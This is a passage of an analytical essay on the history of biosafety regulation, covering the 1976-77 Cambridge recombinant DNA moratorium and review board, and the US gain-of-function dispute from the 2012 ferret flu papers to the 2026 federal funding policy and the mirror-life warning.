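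Harvard biologists were the first to object. Scheffler recounts that one professor threatened to move his offices if the laboratory opened, and that Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors might catch an infection there. Worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a university committee review the plan. According to Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), she had watched *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a deadly microbe from space, the night before a meeting at Harvard about the laboratory. On 8 June a local weekly, the *Boston Phoenix*, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. A secretary noticed the article, and it reached the desk of Mayor Alfred Vellucci.

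### The mayor's monster

Vellucci had quarrelled with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard, the center of the campus, for parking. He believed in putting "constant pressure" on the universities because they could do a lot for the city. But he also had reasons to worry about a laboratory. His voters in East Cambridge lived close to factories, and he suspected that his own father had died of a disease he got from working in the city.

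The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* quotes his press release for the first hearing, in which he wrote that a microorganism could be "just as destructive as a full scale monster". On television he warned of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". Boston newspapers ran headlines about a Harvard "monster" and a "Frankenstein-Lab". The following year he explained himself to Rae Goodell, who was helping to document the dispute at MIT. Leber quotes him as saying that reporters were never satisfied without a touch of Frankenstein, "so I played Frankenstein to the high heavens".

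The monster Vellucci warned about was a microbe, so most of his rhetoric was not enemy framing. He came closer to it when he described the dispute as "the people versus the scientific world". Jonathan King was complaining about a conflict of interest when he told the council that the NIH guidelines were like tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. Cambridge is therefore better evidence about alarm and outside pressure than about attacks on character.

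### Two hearings and a seven-month pause

The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976, before overflowing crowds and television cameras. Protesters carried signs reading "No recombination without representation". Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, and asked them to guarantee that there was no risk, which no scientist could honestly do. Ptashne said the risk was lower than that of crossing the street, but this did not satisfy the councillors.

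David Clem, a councillor, decided he could not judge the science and asked instead who had written the safety rules. He asked Maxine Singer, who was presenting the NIH guidelines, whether civilians should control the military. When she said the question was off topic, he replied that it was the fundamental issue, because people with an interest in an activity should not regulate it. Singer had urged caution at Asilomar, and she told the council she was surprised to find herself "put among those who are not concerned".

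Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work in the city. Ptashne objected that this would stop most of the experiments at Harvard and MIT, including those at the lower safety levels. The council instead voted five to four to ask for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments only, Science for the People reported that autumn.

Some later accounts say that this pause covered all recombinant DNA work. That is probably wrong, because Science for the People complained at the time that the milder experiments were continuing. Accounts also disagree about how long the pause lasted, which depends on which extensions one counts. In September the council unanimously added three months, which took the moratorium to 7 January 1977. Vellucci then wanted another three. *Vellucci Calls for Extension of DNA* reports his argument that the council would have only two days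 to evaluate the citizens' report. Daniel Hayes, who chaired the citizens' group, answered that it would take about 15 minutes to read and 30 to decide on. The council gave Vellucci 30 days. The whole pause lasted seven months, as The Economist's *One city's concern* says, not the six that Leber and others give.

The university scientists cooperated on the September extension. Hayes said his group and the scientists had "mutually agreed" on it before going to the council, as Strike reported in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who defended the research, called himself "fully sympathetic". But Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people took the scientists' willingness to stop as an admission of guilt.

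### How the review board worked

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. He explained his choice of members in a letter of 6 August 1976 (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had wanted supporters and opponents of the research to serve alongside neutral citizens. Sullivan refused because he thought this would create "antagonistic positions" and the partisans would spend their time trying to sway everyone else. Others had wanted a panel of scientists. He refused that too, because the scientists were already divided and he doubted he could find any without preconceived views.

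He chose residents instead, including a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a businessman who had once been mayor (Hayes) and a physician certified in infectious diseases. None of them did biological research, but not all were neutral. Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, who later wrote a history of the controversy, was aligned with Science for the People.

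Sources disagree on whether the board had seven, eight or nine members. Sullivan's letter gives nine, and newspapers counted eight when the board reported in January. The city's health commissioner was the first chairman but had probably left by then, since Hayes had taken over as chairman by September and the city had an acting commissioner by January. Cambridge Day's figure of seven, published fifty years later, is the least reliable.

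The members met twice a week for about four months. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They worked like a jury, hearing each side argue its case, and wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. Like the organisers of Asilomar, they set aside what they called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering. They wrote that a board of scientists might have worried about universities losing money or researchers leaving. They called this worry the "empathy factor" and said it had never affected their own deliberations.

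Meanwhile, both sides tried to win public support. Harvard and MIT researchers set up counters in the street and showed councillors around their laboratories. James Watson and Paul Berg wrote to Vellucci. In September, Meselson and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, debated before 500 people in a Cambridge church. Wald said scornfully that scientists wanted to "play around" with the products of three billion years of evolution, but most of the debate was about hazards, including whether anyone could get rid of the ants in Harvard's biology building.

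### What the board added to the federal rules

The board agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. The council adopted its recommendations on 7 February 1977, and City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) contains the details:

- Every P3 experiment had to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 level, the second of the three federal grades.
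- Nobody could do experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2, which ruled out P4 work.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a representative of the technicians and a member of the community whom the city had approved.
- Institutions had to train all laboratory staff, test altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses.
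- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close the facility.

The committee also had to approve any experiment that the NIH moved to a lower level of containment, so scientists in Cambridge could not automatically benefit when the agency began relaxing its rules less than two years later.

Newspapers described the rules as only slightly stricter than the federal ones, and critics of the research might have expected more. Hayes said the board had borrowed its additions from other groups that had studied the subject. The EK2 requirement, for example, came from a study at the University of Michigan. Hayes called that requirement "one more caution on the experiment, at not much trouble to the researcher", according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. Meselson thought the requirement excessive and said the board's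 standards would be safe for P4 experiments.

### Whether both camps accepted the result

Meselson, who supported the research, had no other reservation about the report and said that its spirit was good. Wald still opposed the research, but he praised the board for educating itself and exercising "sober judgement". The rule therefore came close to being accepted by both sides. Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and joined a 9–0 vote for the ordinance. He then filed an affidavit recording his opposition, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

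Many scientists complied reluctantly. David Baltimore wrote to the MIT provost that he wanted to do research that was "legal by NIH" standards but illegal in Cambridge. "We need to be cloning now," he added. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or Cold Spring Harbor until their own laboratory was ready. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who feared delays, did important cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British centre for research on biological warfare. Melvin Chalfen, the city's new health commissioner, acknowledged that he knew of no other place with such prohibitions, but defended them. If scientists lacked organisms safe enough for an experiment, he wrote, that was "a motivation to create them".

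The rule's early record was also weaker than its reputation suggests. In 1978 another ordinance repealed it by mistake, and by spring 1979 the Biohazards Committee had lost too many members to enforce anything. Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of their grants, so the lapse probably changed little in practice. The universities' good behaviour in those years is therefore weak evidence of loyalty to the city's rule, which a company later revived.

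### Why Biogen came and the Genetics Institute left

In 1980 Biogen, a young biotechnology firm based in Switzerland, was looking for an American site. One of its investors warned that the local committee would limit what it could do in Cambridge. Private companies did not need NIH grants, so outside Cambridge they could often avoid the federal rules. Biogen's American advisers still insisted on being near Harvard or MIT. The vice president who compared sites found nothing suitable in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden were uneasy about the work. He concluded that Cambridge was better because the battle there "has been fought", while nobody knew what the surrounding towns would do.

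The 1977 ordinance dealt with university research, which usually involved less than 10 litres of bacteria at a time. Biogen wanted to grow far more, so the city had to amend the ordinance. At the tense hearings, a former member of the review board said that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". When the board met again, it found that many buildings around the site used wooden sewers that were more than a century old and known for leaking into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers. It also accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but not a new permit decision every year, because a refusal could close a plant that had cost millions.

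In April 1981 the council voted eight to one, with Vellucci opposed, to pass the revised ordinance, which replaced the yearly permit with an annual inspection. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* quotes another councillor, Saundra Graham: "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves". Biogen's president said the ordinance held "no surprises". Both could support it because it gave Graham paid inspectors and Biogen rules it could plan around.

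Ptashne's new company, the Genetics Institute, fared worse in neighboring Somerville, where it chose a former silversmiths' building in late 1980. Somerville had no ordinance on recombinant DNA because no university there did that research. In a letter to the city, the company blamed the early fears about recombinant DNA on "left wing radicals who wanted to exploit the issues for Marxist reasons" and on conservative politicians seeking headlines. Ptashne himself had travelled to North Vietnam in 1971 with Science for the People. The letter was the insiders' work, and it was the plainest enemy framing in either city. It was also unfair, since Berg and other leading biologists had raised the alarm first.

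About 200 residents came to discuss the plan. Ptashne offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. One resident answered that you don't need a Nobel Prize to know that accidents happen. An alderman (a member of the city's governing board) asked how people in Somerville were supposed to feel if scientists had been frightened only five years before. The aldermen would not grant a permit and seemed ready to consider banning the research, so the company gave up on the site in January 1981.

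The insult may not have been why the Genetics Institute lost its laboratory. Scheffler does not report that anyone in Somerville cited the letter, and the alderman's question was about the scientists' own earlier warnings. The company's next attempt, in the Mission Hill district of Boston, also counts against the insult as the explanation. Hundreds of residents turned out there, and some spoke of "venture capital bandits". They had spent years fighting a power plant for the local hospitals and were already organised. Boston ended up with rules much like those of Cambridge. The Genetics Institute did open there, but it had no room to expand into manufacturing and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

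A better explanation is that Cambridge had a committee, a written standard and people who had already learned the subject. Frightened residents in all three places asked similar questions about accidents and waste, and in Cambridge they could take those questions to the committee. The companies also differed, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Biogen wanted to be near MIT whatever the rules were and negotiated for months, while the Genetics Institute would not wait.

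### Taxes, banks and ninety ordinances

Attitudes also changed for financial reasons. In 1980 Massachusetts voters limited property taxes, which gave cities a strong reason to attract businesses. When Biogen asked to expand in 1982, it promised jobs, and no residents came to the hearing to object. That June a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president had to sample water from the sewers and answer pointed questions from officials, but Biogen still opened its new plant the next year.

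The head of the Genetics Institute recalled a private talk with Vellucci, the mayor who had given the Frankenstein speeches, before a 1982 vote on the company's new site. Vellucci told him, "I'm going to roast you, but don't worry I want you here." This is one man's memory, but it fits Vellucci's public joke at the opening of Biogen's plant in 1983 that the company's treasurer was on the way to city hall with the taxes.

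By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA, most of them adopted long after the fear had faded. The industry promoted many of these rules, and in the early 1990s its trade association offered towns a model ordinance similar to Cambridge's. Because laboratories cost far more than offices and are hard to convert, lenders worried that local protests might delay construction, and some asked the Cambridge committee for proof that it had approved a firm. Cambridge's current city code, *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), still requires all recombinant DNA work to be in "strict conformity" with the NIH guidelines. In the city, 130 companies hold permits for this work.

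One company, the Cambridge consulting firm Arthur D. Little, did try confrontation. In the mid-1980s it sued over a separate local ban on toxic chemicals that it was studying for the Defense Department. The state's highest court ruled against the firm, holding that federal law did not override stricter local health rules. The ruling gave cities firmer legal authority over DNA research.

### How much the monster did

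Leber argues that later writers have turned Cambridge into a myth. Much of the history rests on interviews and tapes that the historian Charles Weiner collected at MIT to challenge the idea that science is neutral, and on the book by Krimsky, who had sat on the board. Citizens' committees were already common in Cambridge. Harvard was close to approving the laboratory when the hearings began, and the scientists mostly repeated arguments from their disputes on campus. Science for the People complained that Harvard had even arranged the list of speakers for both sides. By the time Harvard finished the laboratory, the NIH had relaxed its guidelines so far that nobody used the laboratory for P3 experiments.

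These are good reasons to doubt that Cambridge was a triumph of democracy. They cast less doubt on the board's reputation for fairness, because Wald and Meselson, who had no stake in it, praised the board at the time. Baltimore's letter makes clear that research was also affected.

Leber also reports Goodell's more troubling finding that some biologists with doubts kept quiet because they feared isolation or being dismissed as left-wing "kooks". Calling someone a kook is not enemy framing, but colleagues' contempt still silenced these biologists, so the board may have heard fewer critics than there were. Biologists who did speak against the laboratory thought little of Vellucci's speeches.

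Vellucci's monster rhetoric drew the cameras and gave Harvard and MIT a reason to explain themselves in the street. It may also have won the one vote by which the moratorium passed, although no councillor is on record as saying so. It probably did not put the subject on the council's agenda, since worried biologists and the *Phoenix* had already done that. Ann Arbor, Michigan, tried to regulate the research earlier and with much less publicity. The rhetoric did not shape the rules either. Vellucci asked for a two-year ban, a 90-day extension and a permanent ban, and lost each time.

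The review board deserves more of the credit for the rule. The council was split five to four before the board began its work, and it later passed the board's text 9–0. The board's additions dealt with ordinary questions about bacteria, training and illness. But the city had the legal power to impose a ban, and the threat of one gave the universities a reason to cooperate with nine amateurs. They would have had that reason even if the mayor had never mentioned Frankenstein.

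## Gain-of-function research: what changed when a dispute among scientists became partisan

Cambridge left its rules on recombinant DNA to a panel of residents, but the first hard decision about gain-of-function research went to experts. In early 2012 federal officials called the virologist Michael Imperiale from Michigan to Bethesda, Maryland, and gave him drafts of the papers on two experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, a foreign government thought one draft too dangerous to post or email.

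Imperiale belonged to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that people could misuse. Months earlier, the board had unanimously recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to copy the work. That was no longer possible, so members had to choose between full publication and none. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, argued for publication. The board voted for it, though David Relman, a microbiologist, dissented. Imperiale found the public health argument convincing, but he remembers sitting in the airport afterwards and wondering "what if something bad does happen?"

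The flu researchers had meanwhile stopped such experiments, though no law required them to. In January 2012, 39 of them, including the leaders of both ferret teams, announced a 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. But they decided for themselves when to resume, so the pause was hardly a rule they shared with their critics.

### Two petitions and three accidents

Marc Lipsitch, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, came to doubt the research because of a drug-resistant strain of a different flu that had spread around the world a few years earlier. The strain carried a mutation that virologists had already studied. The mutation had severely weakened a common flu virus in the laboratory, but in nature that virus kept evolving until the same mutation helped it. Lipsitch thought that if laboratory results could be this misleading about what a flu virus would do, they were a poor reason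 to risk a pandemic.

In 2014 Lipsitch and a co-author argued that each gain-of-function project carried a small but real risk of starting an outbreak. They based this on records of how often laboratory workers catch the diseases they study. Some virologists replied that the two had misread the records. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the ferret teams, said the work had already shown that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine.

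That July, Lipsitch helped gather about 20 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted to call for a moratorium, while others thought that too hostile to experiments. The Cambridge Working Group, as they called themselves, therefore asked mainly for a careful assessment of risks and benefits, in a statement that hundreds of scientists signed. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, responded by planning a rival group, Scientists for Science, which expressed confidence in existing safety standards and called for open debate. Its statement also drew hundreds of signatures.

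On the podcast where Racaniello revealed this plan, a Columbia colleague, Dickson Despommier, wondered whether the Cambridge scientists were "a reactionary rightist group" and called their view of science "McCarthy-like". This was enemy framing, because Despommier explained a safety concern by the politics of the people who held it. The remark seems to have had no effect on policy.

Accidents had more effect. In June 2014 dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have come into contact with anthrax. On 1 July someone found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storeroom at the NIH, and soon afterwards the public learned that the CDC had shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. M. Anthony Mills points out in *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* (The New Atlantis) that none of these accidents involved altering a virus. But they showed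 that even respected laboratories make mistakes. That autumn the Obama administration stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and two kinds of coronavirus.

Arturo Casadevall, who was at the Cambridge meeting, credits a "huge luck element" for the attention it received. The petition may still have influenced the form of the government's response. The official purpose of the funding pause was to assess risks and benefits, as the Cambridge group had requested.

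### Opponents who still wrote together

Casadevall is hard to assign to a camp. In the year he attended the critics' meeting, he, Imperiale and Don Howard wrote that the knowledge from these experiments might be worth "our risking more than we otherwise might". At the end of 2014, Imperiale also contributed to a joint article in *Nature Reviews Microbiology*, answering the same questions as Lipsitch and Relman, who wanted tighter control, and Ron Fouchier and Paul Duprex, who defended the research.

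The scientists could be blunt in person. At a National Academies workshop in 2015, Fouchier, who had led the other ferret team, attacked a calculation after a presentation on risk, telling Lipsitch, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense."

Another exchange that year shows how easily people take an argument as an accusation. Nicholas Evans, Lipsitch and Meira Levinson argued that gain-of-function research exposes the public to a risk that nobody outside the laboratory has agreed to. They proposed applying principles from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human-subjects research, written after the Nazi doctors' crimes. One is that an experiment should yield benefits that no other method can. Their argument was about consent, but defenders of the research resented what they took as a comparison with Nazi science.

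The two sides never agreed on how likely a pandemic was or which experiments they were arguing about. Mills explains why the experiments are difficult to define. A list of dangerous pathogens leaves out harmless ones that an experiment makes dangerous. A rule based on intentions does not cover accidents such as one in Australia, where researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice unexpectedly made a mouse virus more lethal. A rule based on technique does not cover the risk that a naturally dangerous virus will escape during another kind of study.

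The government chose a narrow definition in 2017, when it ended the funding pause. The new framework, usually called P3CO, required an agency to refer a project for special review if the agency reasonably expected the work to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or virulent in humans. A committee of anonymous members reviewed the project, and the agency made the final decision. The framework also called for "responsible communication" of results. "What in the hell does that mean?" the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm asked in BuzzFeed News' *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses*.

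The 2017 framework covered few projects at first. Two projects from before the 2014 pause resumed, and the committee approved a third with changes, although its funding then went to safer methods. Neither the pause nor the framework covered the coronavirus research that EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, partly subcontracted to the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

Yet researchers whose work was probably harmless were also affected. Seema Lakdawala, a flu virologist, told Undark that biosafety officers at the University of Pittsburgh brought police to her laboratory in 2017 to confiscate bird flu viruses already weakened for safe use. The FBI called, and she hired a lawyer. By her account, the university eventually acknowledged that the viruses were not dangerous. The university says it followed the appropriate procedures.

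Before 2020, scientists in both camps worked under the same rule while asking for it to be replaced. They shared the rule in a weak sense, since many people could not tell what it covered.

### From conspiracy theory to cover-up

In early 2020 some scientists privately wondered whether the new coronavirus had come from a laboratory. Collins and Fauci took part in discussions in which participants acknowledged the possibility. Publicly, however, a March letter in *The Lancet* said that scientists overwhelmingly concluded the virus had come from wildlife. Expert institutions and news organisations dismissed the laboratory theory as baseless and even racist, and social media fact-checkers marked it as misinformation.

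Calling someone a conspiracy theorist denies them what Ignatieff calls standing. Some people did spread wild stories about Wuhan, but the label was also applied to people who asked whether the virus had come from a laboratory, a question the government's leading scientists had considered reasonable enough to discuss. More than a year later, a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act made those discussions public. Laura Kahn, a longtime critic of laboratory safety, told Undark that prominent virologists had made the lab-leak theory taboo and refused to ask whether their field might be responsible.

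By then the argument had become partisan. Late in 2021 Senator Roger Marshall, a Republican, introduced a bill to restrict gain-of-function research. His press release repeatedly mentioned Fauci and "Communist China". Republicans also introduced bills in Texas, Wisconsin and Florida, and Florida's became law in 2023. A new group called Biosafety Now lobbied for strict rules. Its leaders and advisers included Kahn, Richard Ebright and more than a dozen other scientists and policy experts. One of its founders, the molecular biologist Bryce Nickels, said "of course we're yelling", because many members believed that research had caused a pandemic that killed millions and that nothing had changed.

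Nickels and Ebright personally attacked other academics on social media, and both became the subject of a conduct complaint at Rutgers. Nickels disputed the complaint's specific allegations and said that scientists had been abusive to him too. He also distanced himself from Lipsitch's more measured approach. He thought a group of insiders had for years written policy so as not to hinder research, so even people who wanted more safety proposed little.

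In early 2023 dozens of virologists appealed in the *Journal of Virology* for rational discourse and warned that congressional hearings could "add fuel to an anti-science, fear-based movement". That description fits some of their critics, but it would fit Lipsitch or Relman poorly, since both had raised similar concerns for a decade. Felicia Goodrum, a lead author, said that many colleagues no longer wanted to speak publicly because they feared harassment, including messages "saying that you should be dead".

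Scientists outside virology shared this fear. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed scientists who had spoken to the media about covid-19, and 15 percent of the 321 who replied had received death threats. Those who had received threats may have been more likely to reply, and many of them had probably spoken about vaccines or masks. The survey therefore supports Goodrum's claim that the threats were real, but it doesn't show how many came from the gain-of-function dispute.

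Members of both parties could still agree about a specific failure. In May 2024 Democrats joined Republicans in questioning Peter Daszak, the head of EcoHealth Alliance, about his organisation's failure to file reports properly. The Democrats stressed that the investigation had found no evidence that EcoHealth's research started the pandemic. Two weeks later the Biden administration suspended the group's NIH grants.

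### The policy that never took effect

The officials who wrote the next federal rules had reason to change the old ones regardless of the public outcry. In 2022 a Boston team combined parts of two versions of the covid virus without first telling the NIH's infectious disease institute, because the university believed that neither the funding nor the experiment required it. The institute said it would review the work anyway. Gillum and Vogel (2022) saw the uproar over the experiment as a sign that agencies and universities were struggling to interpret the guidance. That October, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) quoted a researcher who called federal review "kind of a black box".

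In February 2022, a scientist who spoke to Undark anonymously applied for money to study why certain natural mutations helped the covid virus spread. The team planned to use a weakened virus. The P3CO committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, after hundreds of hours of paperwork, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

Both camps took part in revising the oversight rules. The biosecurity advisory board published its recommendations in March 2023. Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues (2023) answered the White House's questions about changing the rules in *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO*. Lipsitch and Relman were among the main signatories. From the other camp, Rasmussen, Gronvall and colleagues (2024) wrote in the *Journal of Virology* that oversight was "crucially important" but objected to the advisory board's proposals.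 Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, had long worried that badly written rules would impede useful work on viruses.

The White House released the new policy in May 2024. It covered more experiments than before, but Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that it was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Lipsitch gave it an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance, but complained that the public would learn too little about the projects under review. Gronvall was also largely positive, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but said the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

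Lipsitch, Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero then defended the policy in a newspaper essay, which Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024) summarises. COGR, an association of research universities, was less supportive, saying the policy put "substantial new burdens" on institutions. Even so, the policy was the closest the two camps came to a written rule they could both support. It came four years after the pandemic began and almost three years after Senator Rand Paul attacked Fauci over covid deaths.

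Nobody ever had to follow the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to write a replacement policy. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* says the order invalidated hundreds of hours of preparation by biosafety officers and scientists. Lipsitch gave the order cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while several other experts found its wording vague and too broad.

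### What the 2026 policy forbids

The replacement came out on 28 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that produces any of seven outcomes in a biological agent, if the result could seriously harm society:

1. The agent becomes more harmful.
2. It disrupts useful immunity or makes a vaccine less effective.
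3. It resists treatments or preventive drugs, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
5. It infects different hosts or different parts of the body.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

Earlier rules mostly required review of such experiments and sometimes allowed them. The new policy also drops the old lists of pathogens and applies to any microbe or toxin that can cause harm. The broader scope makes sense because the Australian mouse virus would not have appeared on a list of threats to humans.

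The government will not fund research that has "a substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes, but it may fund research that "could potentially" achieve one if a new review board concludes that the work does not belong in the banned category. Under the policy, research "could potentially" achieve an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but "a substantial risk" is not defined. A virologist who sees a one-in-twenty chance that a mutation will help a virus spread cannot tell from the text whether the experiment needs a review or is banned.

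Other passages are hard to reconcile. Scientists whose work might qualify must write a plan for reducing its risks, and the board uses that plan to decide whether they can proceed. But the definitions say that this is not a plan to "allow for the performance of" dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The introduction says that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the list of banned outcomes says that possible medical benefits should be weighed against the harm.

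The policy addresses some old complaints about secrecy and conflicts of interest. A single board, separate from any one funding agency, will review doubtful projects, publish its members' names and report each year on its recommendations. Its members will include experts in microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement. The board may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, has defended the board, arguing that agencies should not judge projects they want to fund. He also argues, in an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue".

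Scientists who find that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report such an unexpected result, they can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the institution's. Institutions without federal funding do not have these duties, and according to the policy, stopping all private work would take new legislation.

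### Why Lipsitch and Gronvall both object

Lipsitch, now at Stanford, wanted stricter rules for more than a decade. He told *Science* that how officials apply this policy might "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk", which helps explain why it could be either. A lenient board could approve nearly anything by judging the risk insubstantial, and a nervous one could stop routine vaccine work.

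Gronvall is harsher, saying the policy is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. Huxiu's Chinese translation of the same *Science* article, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), also reports her objection that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. That unpredictability is a serious problem for a rule that punishes people who fail to recognise an unexpected result. She adds that earlier administrations tried not to obstruct work against disease, whereas this one treats scientists as the enemy.

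Both criticise the vagueness, but only Gronvall questions the government's motives. In 2025 the NIH paused 40 projects as possible dangerous gain-of-function research. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. Officials also stopped some antibody studies that did not use a pathogen directly. Gronvall's suspicion is understandable, because a government that wanted to punish virologists might make such choices, but officials hurriedly applying a loose definition might make them too.

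The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says it supports robust oversight but that shutting down research in the policy's broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the pressure on other countries to meet American standards. But he told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that at home the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

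Clearer guidance could meet some of these objections. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that flagged projects will stay paused until the agencies issue the guidance and set up the review board. The board was due in October. The deadline for the guidance is unclear, because one passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days, a period that ended in mid-November, and another gives them 180 days. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of new regulations, still advised researchers to watch for the guidance.

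The NIH has moved faster on related rules. In August it proposed a general biosafety policy to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines. Officials first held six regional listening sessions with scientists, biosafety staff and members of the public, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), so the partisan fight has not ended ordinary consultation on laboratory safety. On 13 November the agency told grant recipients how to comply with a new policy that requires them to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers by July 2027.

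### Whether virologists lost by keeping the debate to themselves

Mills argues in The New Atlantis that virologists bear much of the blame for this. For years, they debated risks and benefits in journals and government committees but never argued forcefully to the public that taxpayers should fund such experiments. Experts can estimate a risk, but how much risk a society should bear is a moral and political question. If scientists had argued about it openly and compromised with others, they might have won a more lasting policy. Instead, most Americans first heard of gain-of-function research when someone blamed it for the pandemic.

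The 2024 policy had few defenders outside the expert community. Evans, who wrote the first draft of the Cambridge statement at Lipsitch's house, told Undark that compared with a law, the policy was "like smoke". A president could revoke it with one signature. Broad public support might have made a president more reluctant to do so.

But the discussion at Asilomar was also mostly closed, and the guidelines that followed have lasted for half a century. No engineered bacterium caused an epidemic in those years, or was even widely suspected of causing one. Even voters who had heard a good public case for the research might have turned against it after a pandemic that, by Mills's figure, killed 27 million people.

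Lipsitch and Relman lost as well as the virologists. They had argued their side in the same journals and committees, and they lost the 2024 policy they had worked for. Biosafety Now went to politicians and the public, as Mills recommends, but not to seek a compromise. At the end of 2024, Nickels said he was "encouraged by what I've seen".

The evidence better supports a narrower version of the argument, that secrecy during the pandemic seems to have hurt virologists most. Scientists can hold a technical debate among themselves without hiding it, but Collins and Fauci discussed a laboratory leak in private while others dismissed it in public. An aide to Fauci later used a private email account to avoid public records requests, and an anonymous review committee added to the problem. Critics who already suspected a cover-up could point to all of this, whether or not the public had an opinion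 about experiments on ferrets.

### Mirror life, where the camps signed together

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then spread with little to stop it. Nobody has made one, and the scientists said nobody should unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. The signatories included Kate Adamala, who had worked towards making a mirror cell, and Relman and Inglesby, who had spent years asking for tighter control of virus research.

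This agreement resembles the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 because people who might have done the work asked others not to do it. They had not faced a hostile campaign. But the agreement was also much easier to reach than one on viruses would have been, because few careers or grants depended on finished mirror bacteria and no one was blaming Adamala for a pandemic. The case shows that biologists could still cooperate across the old divide in 2024, but not that politeness alone would have settled the flu dispute.

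The warning was not binding, but the 2026 policy turned it into a funding ban through a footnote that added mirror organisms to the first of the seven forbidden outcomes. According to Huxiu, scientists disagree about this, and some think a ban is premature.

### Whether hostility blocked the rules or produced them

American rules became stricter after 2020 despite the hostility. Lipsitch and Gronvall, who came from different expert camps, both found much to like in the 2024 policy at a time when senators were accusing scientists of mass death. This is evidence against the view that enemy framing prevents shared rules, at least when most of the abuse comes from people who are not drafting them. Lipsitch and Gronvall had been disagreeing about hazards and paperwork, and the senators' accusations gave neither of them a reason to distrust the other.

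Hostile pressure produced political action more readily than agreement among scientists. In September 2024 a bill by Rand Paul to create an independent review board won the support of 14 of the 15 members of a Senate committee, and its Democratic chairman called it "a good compromise". Paul's attacks on Fauci had not deterred the Democrats. Many experts were less supportive. The American Society for Microbiology opposed the bill, three biosafety professionals called it "deeply flawed", and Nickels, who had advised on it, described it as a de facto ban.

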